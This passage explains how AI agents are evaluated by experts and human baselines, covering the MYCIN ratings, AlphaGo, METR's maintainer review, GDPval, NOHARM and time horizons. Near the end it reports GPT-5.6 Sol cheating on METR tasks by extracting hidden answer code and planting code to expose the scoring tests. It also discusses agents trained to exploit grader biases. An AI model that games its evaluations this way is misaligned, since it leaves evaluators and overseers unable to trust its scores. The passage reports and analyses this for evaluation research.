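$$p_e = 0.535^2 + 0.465^2 \approx 0.50.$$

The statistic kappa measures how far the observed agreement, $p_o$, exceeds chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

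$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.591 - 0.502}{1 - 0.502} \approx 0.18.$$

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, so 0.18 is low. The vote counts tell a similar story. If each rater had tossed a coin that landed on "acceptable" 53.5% of the time, about 70 of the 100 prescriptions would have lacked a two-thirds majority. The specialists reduced that number to 53. (*The Problem of Evaluation* gives the prescribers' average score as 0.585 rather than 0.535, which does not match the published ratings. Using it would lower kappa to about 0.16.)

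The correction for chance matters even more when raters give one answer most of the time. If two raters each accepted 90% of an agent's decisions, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 91% would then give a kappa of only 0.5.

A panel's average can still be useful when its individual members agree little, because some of their differences cancel out. If we treat 0.18 as the reliability of one rater, a standard formula for averages gives an eight-person panel a reliability of a little over 0.6. The vote counts of two similar panels rating the same prescriptions would correlate at about that level. To reach 0.8, a panel would need about 19 raters.

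In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, looked for a pattern behind the disagreement and found none that explained much of it. Agreement varied little from patient to patient or from prescriber to prescriber, so the researchers could not remove most of the disagreement by setting a few of either aside. Differences in leniency also explained little, since pairs of raters with similar overall acceptance rates agreed hardly more often than other pairs (a rank correlation of 0.04). Letsinger found hints of two schools of thought, one with three raters and one with two, but a sixth rater agreed more than average with members of both.

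Letsinger also found many duplicates among the 100 prescriptions. After he grouped those that were the same for practical purposes, an average of 4.2 different treatments per patient remained. Two raters who disagreed about one popular treatment could therefore be counted as disagreeing four times. The study effectively covered 42 separate questions, not 100, which is another reason to treat small differences with caution.

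The duplicates made it possible to check whether each rater was consistent. In 15 ratings, a specialist rejected a treatment identical to the one they had just recommended. In another 22, a specialist gave different ratings to identical treatments for the same patient. These 37 ratings were 4.6% of the 800. Letsinger suspected that the doses were partly to blame. Raters were told to judge only the choice of drug, but the form also showed doses, and some raters seem to have rejected the right drug because they disliked the dose. The true rate may be higher, since this check could detect inconsistency only where treatments were identical.

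Most of the raters' own treatments matched one of the ten prescriptions, so Letsinger could also see how often the other raters approved them. Half of this national panel scored higher than MYCIN, which had outscored the nine human prescribers. The raters had an advantage, because nothing stopped them from looking at the ten suggestions before settling on a treatment. Even so, these leading specialists approved only 69.9% of each other's choices on average, so an adviser who equalled them could not expect to score much higher in a similar review.

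### Designing a better review

These results suggest several rules for anyone who wants experts to judge an agent. The most obvious is to blind the raters, which requires putting all decisions in the same format as well as removing names. If people write "penicillin" and the program prints a page of dosing instructions, the raters will soon learn to recognise the program. The evaluator can check the blinding by asking raters at the end to guess which decisions came from a machine. Long written answers are harder to disguise than a list of drugs, which matters because researchers now use the same design to evaluate language models.

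Raters should see the agent's decisions mixed with decisions made by people of several skill levels. The experts' scores show what score is realistic, and the novices' scores show whether the raters can tell good decisions from bad ones. It also helps if the raters come from outside the institution that built the agent, and if someone with no knowledge of the agent picks the cases.

Raters should commit to their own answer before they see anyone else's. Raters in the MYCIN study were asked to do this on a paper form, which could not enforce it, but software can lock the first answer before showing the next page. Committing first limits how much the other answers influence the rater's own choice, and gives the evaluator expert decisions to compare with the agent's.

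A rating scale should separate "not my choice" from "unacceptable". The meningitis study had about four different treatments per patient, so a scale that counted only exact matches would have rated many sound prescriptions as failures. The categories are also worth reporting separately. Yu and colleagues combined "equivalent" and "acceptable alternative" in their published table, so readers cannot tell how often the raters would have done the same as MYCIN and how often they only found its advice acceptable.

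Some items should appear twice, with the repeat disguised, so the evaluator can measure how often raters contradict themselves. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index also needs such repeats. If a rater often answers the same question differently, their disagreement with colleagues may partly reflect carelessness rather than a real difference of opinion. A few planned repeats are enough. The meningitis study had far more than it needed, and merging most of its duplicates would have left the raters time to consider more patients.

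The form should also include only what raters need. Showing doses that raters were supposed to ignore probably caused some of the inconsistent ratings. A simpler checklist let the developers finish the meningitis study in less than half the time the previous study took.

### Unfamiliar decisions and move 37

Even a well-designed review can go wrong if experts reject a decision because it is better than anything they know. The usual example comes from a Go match in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players normally make this move closer to the edge. Google put the chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's move at 1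 in 10,000.

Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating on the game, placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he thought someone had entered the wrong move. A viewer in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* recalls that commentators first suspected an input error, then said they didn't understand the move, then called it bad, and only later changed their minds. In a blinded review that allowed a minute per move, the commentators might well have marked it "not acceptable". Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but he told DeepMind that the move convinced him it was creative.

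Later analysis supports AlphaGo's move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that the Go program KataGo would have played one other exchange first and then the same move. KataGo's main developer adds in the online discussion that a recent version gives the move a probability of about 25% before it searches ahead. However, its estimate of who is winning barely changes over the next few moves, and AlphaGo had other options that were about equally good. Move 37 therefore shows that experts can be wrong to dismiss an unfamiliar decision, but it is weak evidence that the decision they dismissed was better than the alternatives.

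The 1 in 10,000 figure doesn't change this, because it measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Many terrible moves are just as rare, since good players avoid them.

AlphaGo's openings are stronger evidence for the objection. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes an early corner invasion that players had long considered unsuitable for the opening because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo played it without some of the usual follow-up moves, and at least one professional soon tried this version in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, won a tournament game using another AlphaGo sequence that most players would not have considered. One win proves little, and this is DeepMind's own account, but KataGo's developer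 also reports that standard openings have changed a lot. In many of the 60 games that a later version of AlphaGo won without a loss, the human was already in serious trouble by the end of the opening, according to evaluations by modern programs. Reviewers who relied on the opening theory of 2015 would probably have marked down some of the AlphaGo moves that caused this trouble.

Go players could discover this because games have winners and because stronger programs can re-examine old decisions. Scientific American describes a study in which researchers used KataGo to rate 5.8 million human moves from 1950 onwards, simulating 10,000 continuations after each one. Even this standard is fallible, as KataGo's developer says that professionals still occasionally calculate sharp tactical fights better than the best programs. Lantz, in *go lives*, reports that in 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin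 Jinseo won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start.

Medicine has no equivalent of KataGo against which to check the raters' judgments. The raters rejected MYCIN's choice of penicillin, although the drug would have worked against the organism that turned out to be responsible. MYCIN may have weighed the evidence better than the raters did, or it may have been lucky, since a second drug would have protected the patient against other organisms that nobody had yet ruled out. Ten cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

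A low acceptability rating is therefore a reason to investigate an agent's decisions, and a stronger one when raters can name a specific harm, such as an untreated infection, than when they only find the choice strange. A high rating shows that the decisions meet current professional standards, but not whether they exceed them. One remedy is to show raters the reasons for the decision and its expected consequences, ask them to rate it again, and report both ratings. If approval rises sharply, the raters may have first rejected the decision because it was unfamiliar, but a persuasive explanation can also lead them to approve a bad decision.

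## Expert review of today's AI agents

The specialists who reviewed MYCIN judged short lists of drugs. Today's agents write computer programs, business reports and research papers, which take experts much longer to assess. Evaluators therefore often rely on automated checks, and what those checks miss is clearest in programming.

### Code that passes its tests

Many developers measure programming agents with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent changes a project's code, and automated tests check whether the change fixes the problem. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, would also read the code. The maintainer might reject a working change because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions.

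In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used GitHub, as they normally do for code review, and either accepted each change or asked for more work. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI.

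For calibration, METR added 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR used that rate as its benchmark for human work and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. The maintainers judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches.

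After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without it. The two gaps imply that 57.6% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted 22.7%. The adjustment divides 22.7% by 0.68, which gives 33.4%, or 24.2 points below 57.6%. These figures assume that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 31 failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

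The adjustment depends heavily on the human acceptance rate, and with only 47 changes, chance could move that rate by about 13 points in either direction. The gap would be about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%. The gap also appeared in each project (18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest), so there is good evidence that it exists, though its size is uncertain.

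METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that broke the project's rules. More seriously, some changes fixed the problem but broke other code, and some did not solve the problem at all, although they had passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its test-passing code did not work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

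These results do not show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. The blinding was imperfect too. Maintainers might have recognised human changes that were already part of the project, which could have raised the human acceptance rate and made the adjusted gap look larger than it was. On the other hand, the agents benefited because the maintainers ignored the lack of tests that a project would normally require.

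METR's *Research Update* of 2025, an earlier and smaller study, had similar results. It tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but when METR's staff read 15 of its changes, they found none that a project could have accepted without revision. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task.

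This earlier study had no human-written changes for calibration, and its reviewers were not blinded and did not maintain the projects. Four rejections are also weak evidence, because even if half of all test-passing changes were acceptable, all four would fail review about 6% of the time.

### Professional work in 44 occupations

A maintainer's verdict depends on how strict that maintainer is. A direct comparison avoids part of this problem, because the expert only has to say which of two pieces of work is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method for 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and film editors. The researchers work at OpenAI, which makes some of the models they tested.

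Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product that took a professional seven hours on average to make. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each model made three products per task and three experts graded each one, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

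In 2025, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The most recent result that clearly comes from human graders is roughly 74% for the top model, reported in a *GDPval* poster that the same team presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The poster treats 50% as the point where a model equals the professionals, but the score counts ties as well as wins, so 50% is too low if there are many ties. If a model and a professional are equally good and experts declare a tie in 20% of comparisons, the model should win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. A score of 74% still indicates an advantage for the model unless experts declared ties in nearly half of all comparisons.

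The researchers removed the models' names from the files but left the style of the work unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so some experts may have guessed which work came from a machine. Each task came with all the necessary information and allowed only one attempt. In practice, a lawyer might first have to ask the client what kind of document is needed. A high score therefore shows that a model can produce good work from a clear request, which is only part of a professional's job.

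OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports a higher rate of wins and ties, 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Its results table does not show whether people or a model did the grading, so 74% is the safer figure for human judgement.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, adapted OpenAI's GDPval tasks into a separate benchmark called GDPval-AA. It uses automated grading and ranks models against each other on the Elo scale used in chess. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, the grader would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. This ranking does not measure whether either model's work is as good as a professional's.

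### Research graded by the original researchers

An agent doing research gets much less guidance than one doing a GDPval task, because it also has to choose the experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished papers, as supplied by the papers' authors. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents tried to answer the questions without seeing the papers, and the original authors graded the results as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

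Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own use of the model, and separate funds for computing. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault they could not fix was in the software that ran them. Eleven of the researchers' colleagues had answered a question about this beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

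The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas received a 2 and the one on tabular data a 1. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up when the results were poor, and presented the failures as general findings. The agent working on tabular data abandoned six approaches within 14 hours and made no further fundamental change of direction in the remaining 110 hours.

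The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because blinded conference review has serious faults of its own. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

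Some of the evidence does not depend on the reviewers' sympathies. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The researchers also repeated the tabular-data task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw many of the same failures. This agent used its budget differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but its experiments were also too small and it made no new contribution.

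The study covered only two papers, a very small sample, and had no human work for comparison. A junior researcher given six days might also have received a 1 or a 2. Members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which may have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. The results support only the claim that these agents handled the engineering of two research projects well and the scientific judgement badly.

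### Harm in medical advice

In medicine, an overall score can hide a single dangerous mistake. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) therefore had physicians rate individual actions instead of whole answers. They based 100 cases on real messages in which Stanford physicians had asked specialists for advice. For each case, eight language models suggested actions a physician might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and physicians checked that each was plausible. The resulting lists contained 4,249 actions.

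Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing each other's ratings. The scale ran from 1 to 9:

- **7 to 9:** the physician should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission.
- **4 to 6:** the value of the action is uncertain.
- **1 to 3:** the physician should not take the action, so recommending it is an error of commission.

A rating of 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

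This design makes blinding easy because the physicians rate actions rather than the systems that recommend them. Researchers can also score a new model without assembling another panel. But the score ignores any recommendation that is not on the list, even if it is dangerous or better than anything the panel considered.

The three ratings fell within a three-point span, such as 7, 8 and 9, for 95.5% of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate. Three ratings chosen at random would be that close only 19% of the time. These figures are not comparable with those from the MYCIN meningitis study, where agreement looked much worse. The 95.5% leaves out the actions classed as uncertain, where physicians are most likely to disagree. Judging one action, such as a urine test for a suspected urinary infection, is also probably easier than judging a complete prescription for a difficult case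 of meningitis.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice contained an error with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a reviewer who looked only for dangerous recommendations would have missed most of them.

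The models also made errors of commission. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next infusion more slowly, after drugs to prevent a reaction.

The scoring method may exaggerate the number of omissions. It often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a general physician may not treat as part of a reply. Wu and colleagues warn that the percentages describe performance on these cases and do not predict how many real patients would suffer harm.

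The same paper reports a randomised study from April 2026, in which 101 American physicians each wrote treatment plans for six of the cases. They used ordinary reference sources for two cases, had access to GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with ordinary sources alone. However, physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than either the plans they wrote or GPT-5.4's advice alone.

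The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so the improvement is good evidence that access to AI helped physicians write better plans, as measured by the lists. It doesn't show that patients would have done better, since no patient was treated based on these plans. More thorough plans also score higher on the lists, and a busy physician may leave out advice that a language model would routinely include.

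### Language models as graders

To score thousands of written answers, Wu and colleagues used language models to match each one to the physicians' list of actions. OpenAI trained a model to predict which piece of work the GDPval experts would prefer. Such graders are fast and cheap, but an evaluator has to check that their results agree with experts' judgments.

The usual check is to give a model and several experts the same items and count how often they agree. On GDPval, the automated grader agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader's score should be compared with 71% rather than with 100%, because a grader cannot match every expert when the experts themselves differ. If we ignore ties, tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement. The grader was 16 points better than chance and the experts were 21 points better, so the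 grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' improvement over chance. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) states that the grader is less reliable than the experts and does not replace them.

Human agreement is not an upper limit, however. Suppose that in every comparison 82% of experts prefer one product and 18% prefer the other. Two experts chosen at random will agree with probability

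$$0.82^2 + 0.18^2 \approx 0.70,$$

but a grader that always chose the majority's favourite would agree with a random expert 82% of the time. A grader can thus match experts better than they match each other without having better judgement than the experts as a group.

The NOHARM grader agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. Across 1,410 judgements about whether an answer contained a given action, the average kappa was 0.804 between the grader and physicians and 0.784 between physicians, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. But the grader's task was much easier than the GDPval grader's, because physicians had already decided which actions were good or harmful and the model only had to find them in the text. Leaving the medical judgement to people and automating only the matching is a sensible way to use a model grader.

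A model grader can be biased even when agreement is high. The quirks of human raters on a panel differ and partly cancel out, but a single model may repeat the same mistake on every item, such as favouring answers written in its own style. Adding more tasks does not remove this kind of error. Wu and colleagues checked for such bias by comparing graders from different companies, and found that Claude and Gemini graders still gave OpenAI's models the highest scores.

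The test items must also include both good and bad work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had an AI reviewer assess their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. The human experts rejected the final papers too, but a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them just as well. The AI reviewer also mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. Another reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

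A further problem arises when developers use a grader to improve an agent and then use the same grader to test it. Suppose that an answer's score is $s = q + e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the grader's error, both measured from their averages. If the two are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

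$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s.$$

If a grader's errors vary as much as the quality of the answers does, an answer that scores 10 points above the mean is, on average, only 5 points better than the mean answer, and the other 5 points are grading error. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers therefore improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores.

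Training an agent to score well with the grader can do more damage, because the agent may learn to produce whatever the grader overrates. An opponent trained against KataGo similarly learned to reach positions that KataGo misjudged. The grader's earlier agreement with experts is then weak evidence that its scores are still accurate, because that agreement was measured on answers written before the training.

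New test cases solve only part of this problem. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. To simulate cheating, they gave one model the expert answers to the published cases and trained another on them. Both models scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the private ones. Private cases can therefore expose memorised answers, but not an agent that has learned to exploit the grader's biases, because the same grader marks both sets.

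Having people grade the improved agent's work solves that problem. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 better instructions and used a second GPT-5 to choose the best of four attempts. Human experts then preferred the agent's work 5 percentage points more often, so the improvement was not merely an artifact of using a model to choose.

Software tests are also automated graders, and developers often train programming agents by rewarding code that passes them. METR suggested in 2025 that this training might make agents better at what tests measure than at qualities like clear documentation. The later gap between test results and maintainers' judgments fits that explanation but does not confirm it, because METR did not compare agents trained with and without such rewards.

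## Comparison with competent people

Besides having experts review an agent's decisions one at a time, an evaluator can give competent people the same task and compare the results. Without that comparison, a score such as MYCIN's early 75% approval rate is hard to interpret.

### What a human baseline must specify

A claim that an agent performs "above human level" could mean that it beat a few bored students or the best specialist in the world. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should report when they test AI models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Their items on human baselines would suit almost any task:

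- **The people:** how many took part, what their qualifications were, how the developer recruited them, and anything that might make them unrepresentative, such as all coming from one research group.
- **Their results:** an average or another suitable summary, its margin of error, and any differences between the people's test and the model's.
- **The conditions:** how much time people had and how much they used, which tools were available, and how the developer motivated them to do well.

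The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could comply with it and still run a poor test, but readers could at least see the faults. McCaslin and colleagues cite several common faults from Wei and colleagues' *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* (2025). Many baselines include too few people. Some reports claim that a model beats the human average without explaining how expert those people were. Some developers also give people a shortened test to save money, which makes the human and model scores harder to compare.

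Even the number of participants can be hard to establish. *Think Fast* (2026) timed people on problems from 12 benchmark families and reports 733 attempts, of which 495 succeeded. The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks and kept 31 participation records, but their two sets of records shared no participant identifier, so readers cannot tell how many different people produced the times.

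The choice between an average and a best result can decide who wins. If a person or an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

An agent scored on its best of five attempts would far outscore equally able people given one. In practice, the extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. That is easy when a program either opens a file or crashes, but much harder when five diagnoses all sound plausible.

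McCaslin and colleagues use an invented model report to illustrate how large the effect can be. Fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, but 63.7% with extra software, more computing and the best of five answers. A developer could say the same model scored well below the experts or level with them, depending on which result it used.

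### Atari games and the human-normalised score

Researchers have long tested game-playing agents on several dozen games for the Atari console. A good score might be 20 points in one game and 100,000 in another, so raw scores cannot be averaged sensibly. The human-normalised score puts them on one scale:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

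Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. If random play scores 10 points, the human 110 and the agent 160, the result is (160 − 10)/(110 − 10) = 1.5, or 150%. The result is 0 if the agent matches random play and 1 if it matches the human.

The agent's percentage depends heavily on which human supplies the 110 points. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argued that the usual baseline was closer to a beginner than to an expert. They collected world records for 58 games and found that the median record was about 4,400% on the usual scale. In the example above, a record of that size would be 4,410 points, and the agent that scored 150% would score only (160 − 10)/(4,410 − 10), or 3.4%, against it.

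Rainbow, then one of the best general game-playing programs, had a median score of about 200% on the usual scale, but its published scores gave a median of 4.2% when human world records were the baseline. Toromanoff and colleagues built an improved version, Rainbow-IQN, and tested it under stricter rules. It beat the world record in four games, but its median against the records was 3.1%.

World records are a harsh standard, however. A record is the best game by the best of many players, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues averaged an agent's score over 100 consecutive games. Their results show that the agents scored far below the best human games, but not whether they would have lost to a practised player on an ordinary day. Comparing the agents with the usual human baseline doesn't show this either if that baseline represents a beginner.

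*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes a later agent that beat the usual human baseline in all 57 games of a standard set, but disputes that this made it superhuman. It argues that agents should be compared with world records, and that a superhuman agent should also learn more efficiently than people do. Rainbow, another agent, trained on 200 million frames per game, which is about 926 hours of play at normal speed. Learning speed matters if an agent must adapt to new games, but it is weak evidence of how well a fully trained agent decides.

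### METR's time horizon

Points cannot put finding a fact online and repairing a large program on the same scale, but the time people need for each can. In Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR used this idea to define a 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that an agent completes half the time. The measurement has five steps:

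1. METR assembles software tasks that a program can score automatically. The first version had 170, from picking out a certain type of file (three seconds) to making a financial program run 30 times faster (eight hours).
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks while METR times them. For the longer tasks, these are contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity.
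3. METR calculates each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
4. The agent attempts each task several times.
5. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If $t$ is the length of a task, $h$ the agent's time horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

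$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is 50%. An agent with a horizon of 120 minutes and a steepness of 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 77% on 30-minute tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. Its predicted success rate is 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar difference in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

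In the original study, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

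A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR examined GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

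### Whose time sets the scale

The contractors are skilled but do not know the projects they work on. Kwa and colleagues compared them with the maintainers of one of METR's own software projects. Contractors attempted four problems and took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One fault took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

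The sample is very small, but it shows how much the baseline matters. If the same ratio held elsewhere, an agent with an 80-minute horizon would be doing work that takes an experienced insider about 4 to 16 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

Leaving out failed attempts pushes the estimates in the opposite direction. If one person finishes in three hours and two others give up after five, METR records a length of three hours. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that people succeeded in 61% of attempts on HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks. Only 110 of its 189 tasks had at least one successful attempt. Kwa and colleagues say they left failures out because many had causes irrelevant to an AI model, such as boredom or a lack of the right expertise.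 They acknowledge that this makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are.

The payment scheme added to the problem because METR paid bonuses for success and for beating other people's times, so contractors could earn more by abandoning a difficult task and starting another. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the incentives made this figure artificially low. Taken literally, it would mean that an AI model with a two-hour horizon outperforms the people who set the scale.

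*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that the 50% target is not based on any human success rate. Competent people might also fail more than half the time on sufficiently long and difficult tasks, so an agent's low success rate on those tasks would not show that people do better. A direct comparison would report both people's and the agent's success rates at each task length, and would use a payment scheme that did not reward people for giving up.

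### How stable the estimates are

Some of these errors matter less for comparing models than for judging any one of them. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the rate of growth than in individual horizons. But the rate also depends on the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a revised set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. (METR corrected a separate fitting error in March, so the individual estimates from January are not its latest.)

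The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 AI models by letting the data determine how difficulty changes with human time. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

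Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did. This result means that equal steps on METR's chart need not represent equal gains in ability.

Rankings of models may be less sensitive to the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted two types of curve to results on a collection of mathematical programming problems, and both gave much the same ranking. The horizons, though, depended on the human baseline and the kind of task.

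### Long tasks and the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

The strongest agents now succeed on most of METR's tasks, so their horizons depend on the few longest ones, which have the weakest human data. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five and uses estimates for the other 26. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours measured with these tasks are unreliable.

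In June 2026, METR (2026) ran into a further difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions that would reveal the tests METR used for scoring. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

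| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Because METR discarded the attempts, it had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

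Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for judging whether an agent's decisions are sensible, because an agent that breaks the rules has not done the job. But it may understate what the agent could do honestly, since an agent that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. Counting cheating as success gives the agent credit for work it did not do. Reporting a single horizon would have hidden this choice, which changes the result by a factor of more than 20.

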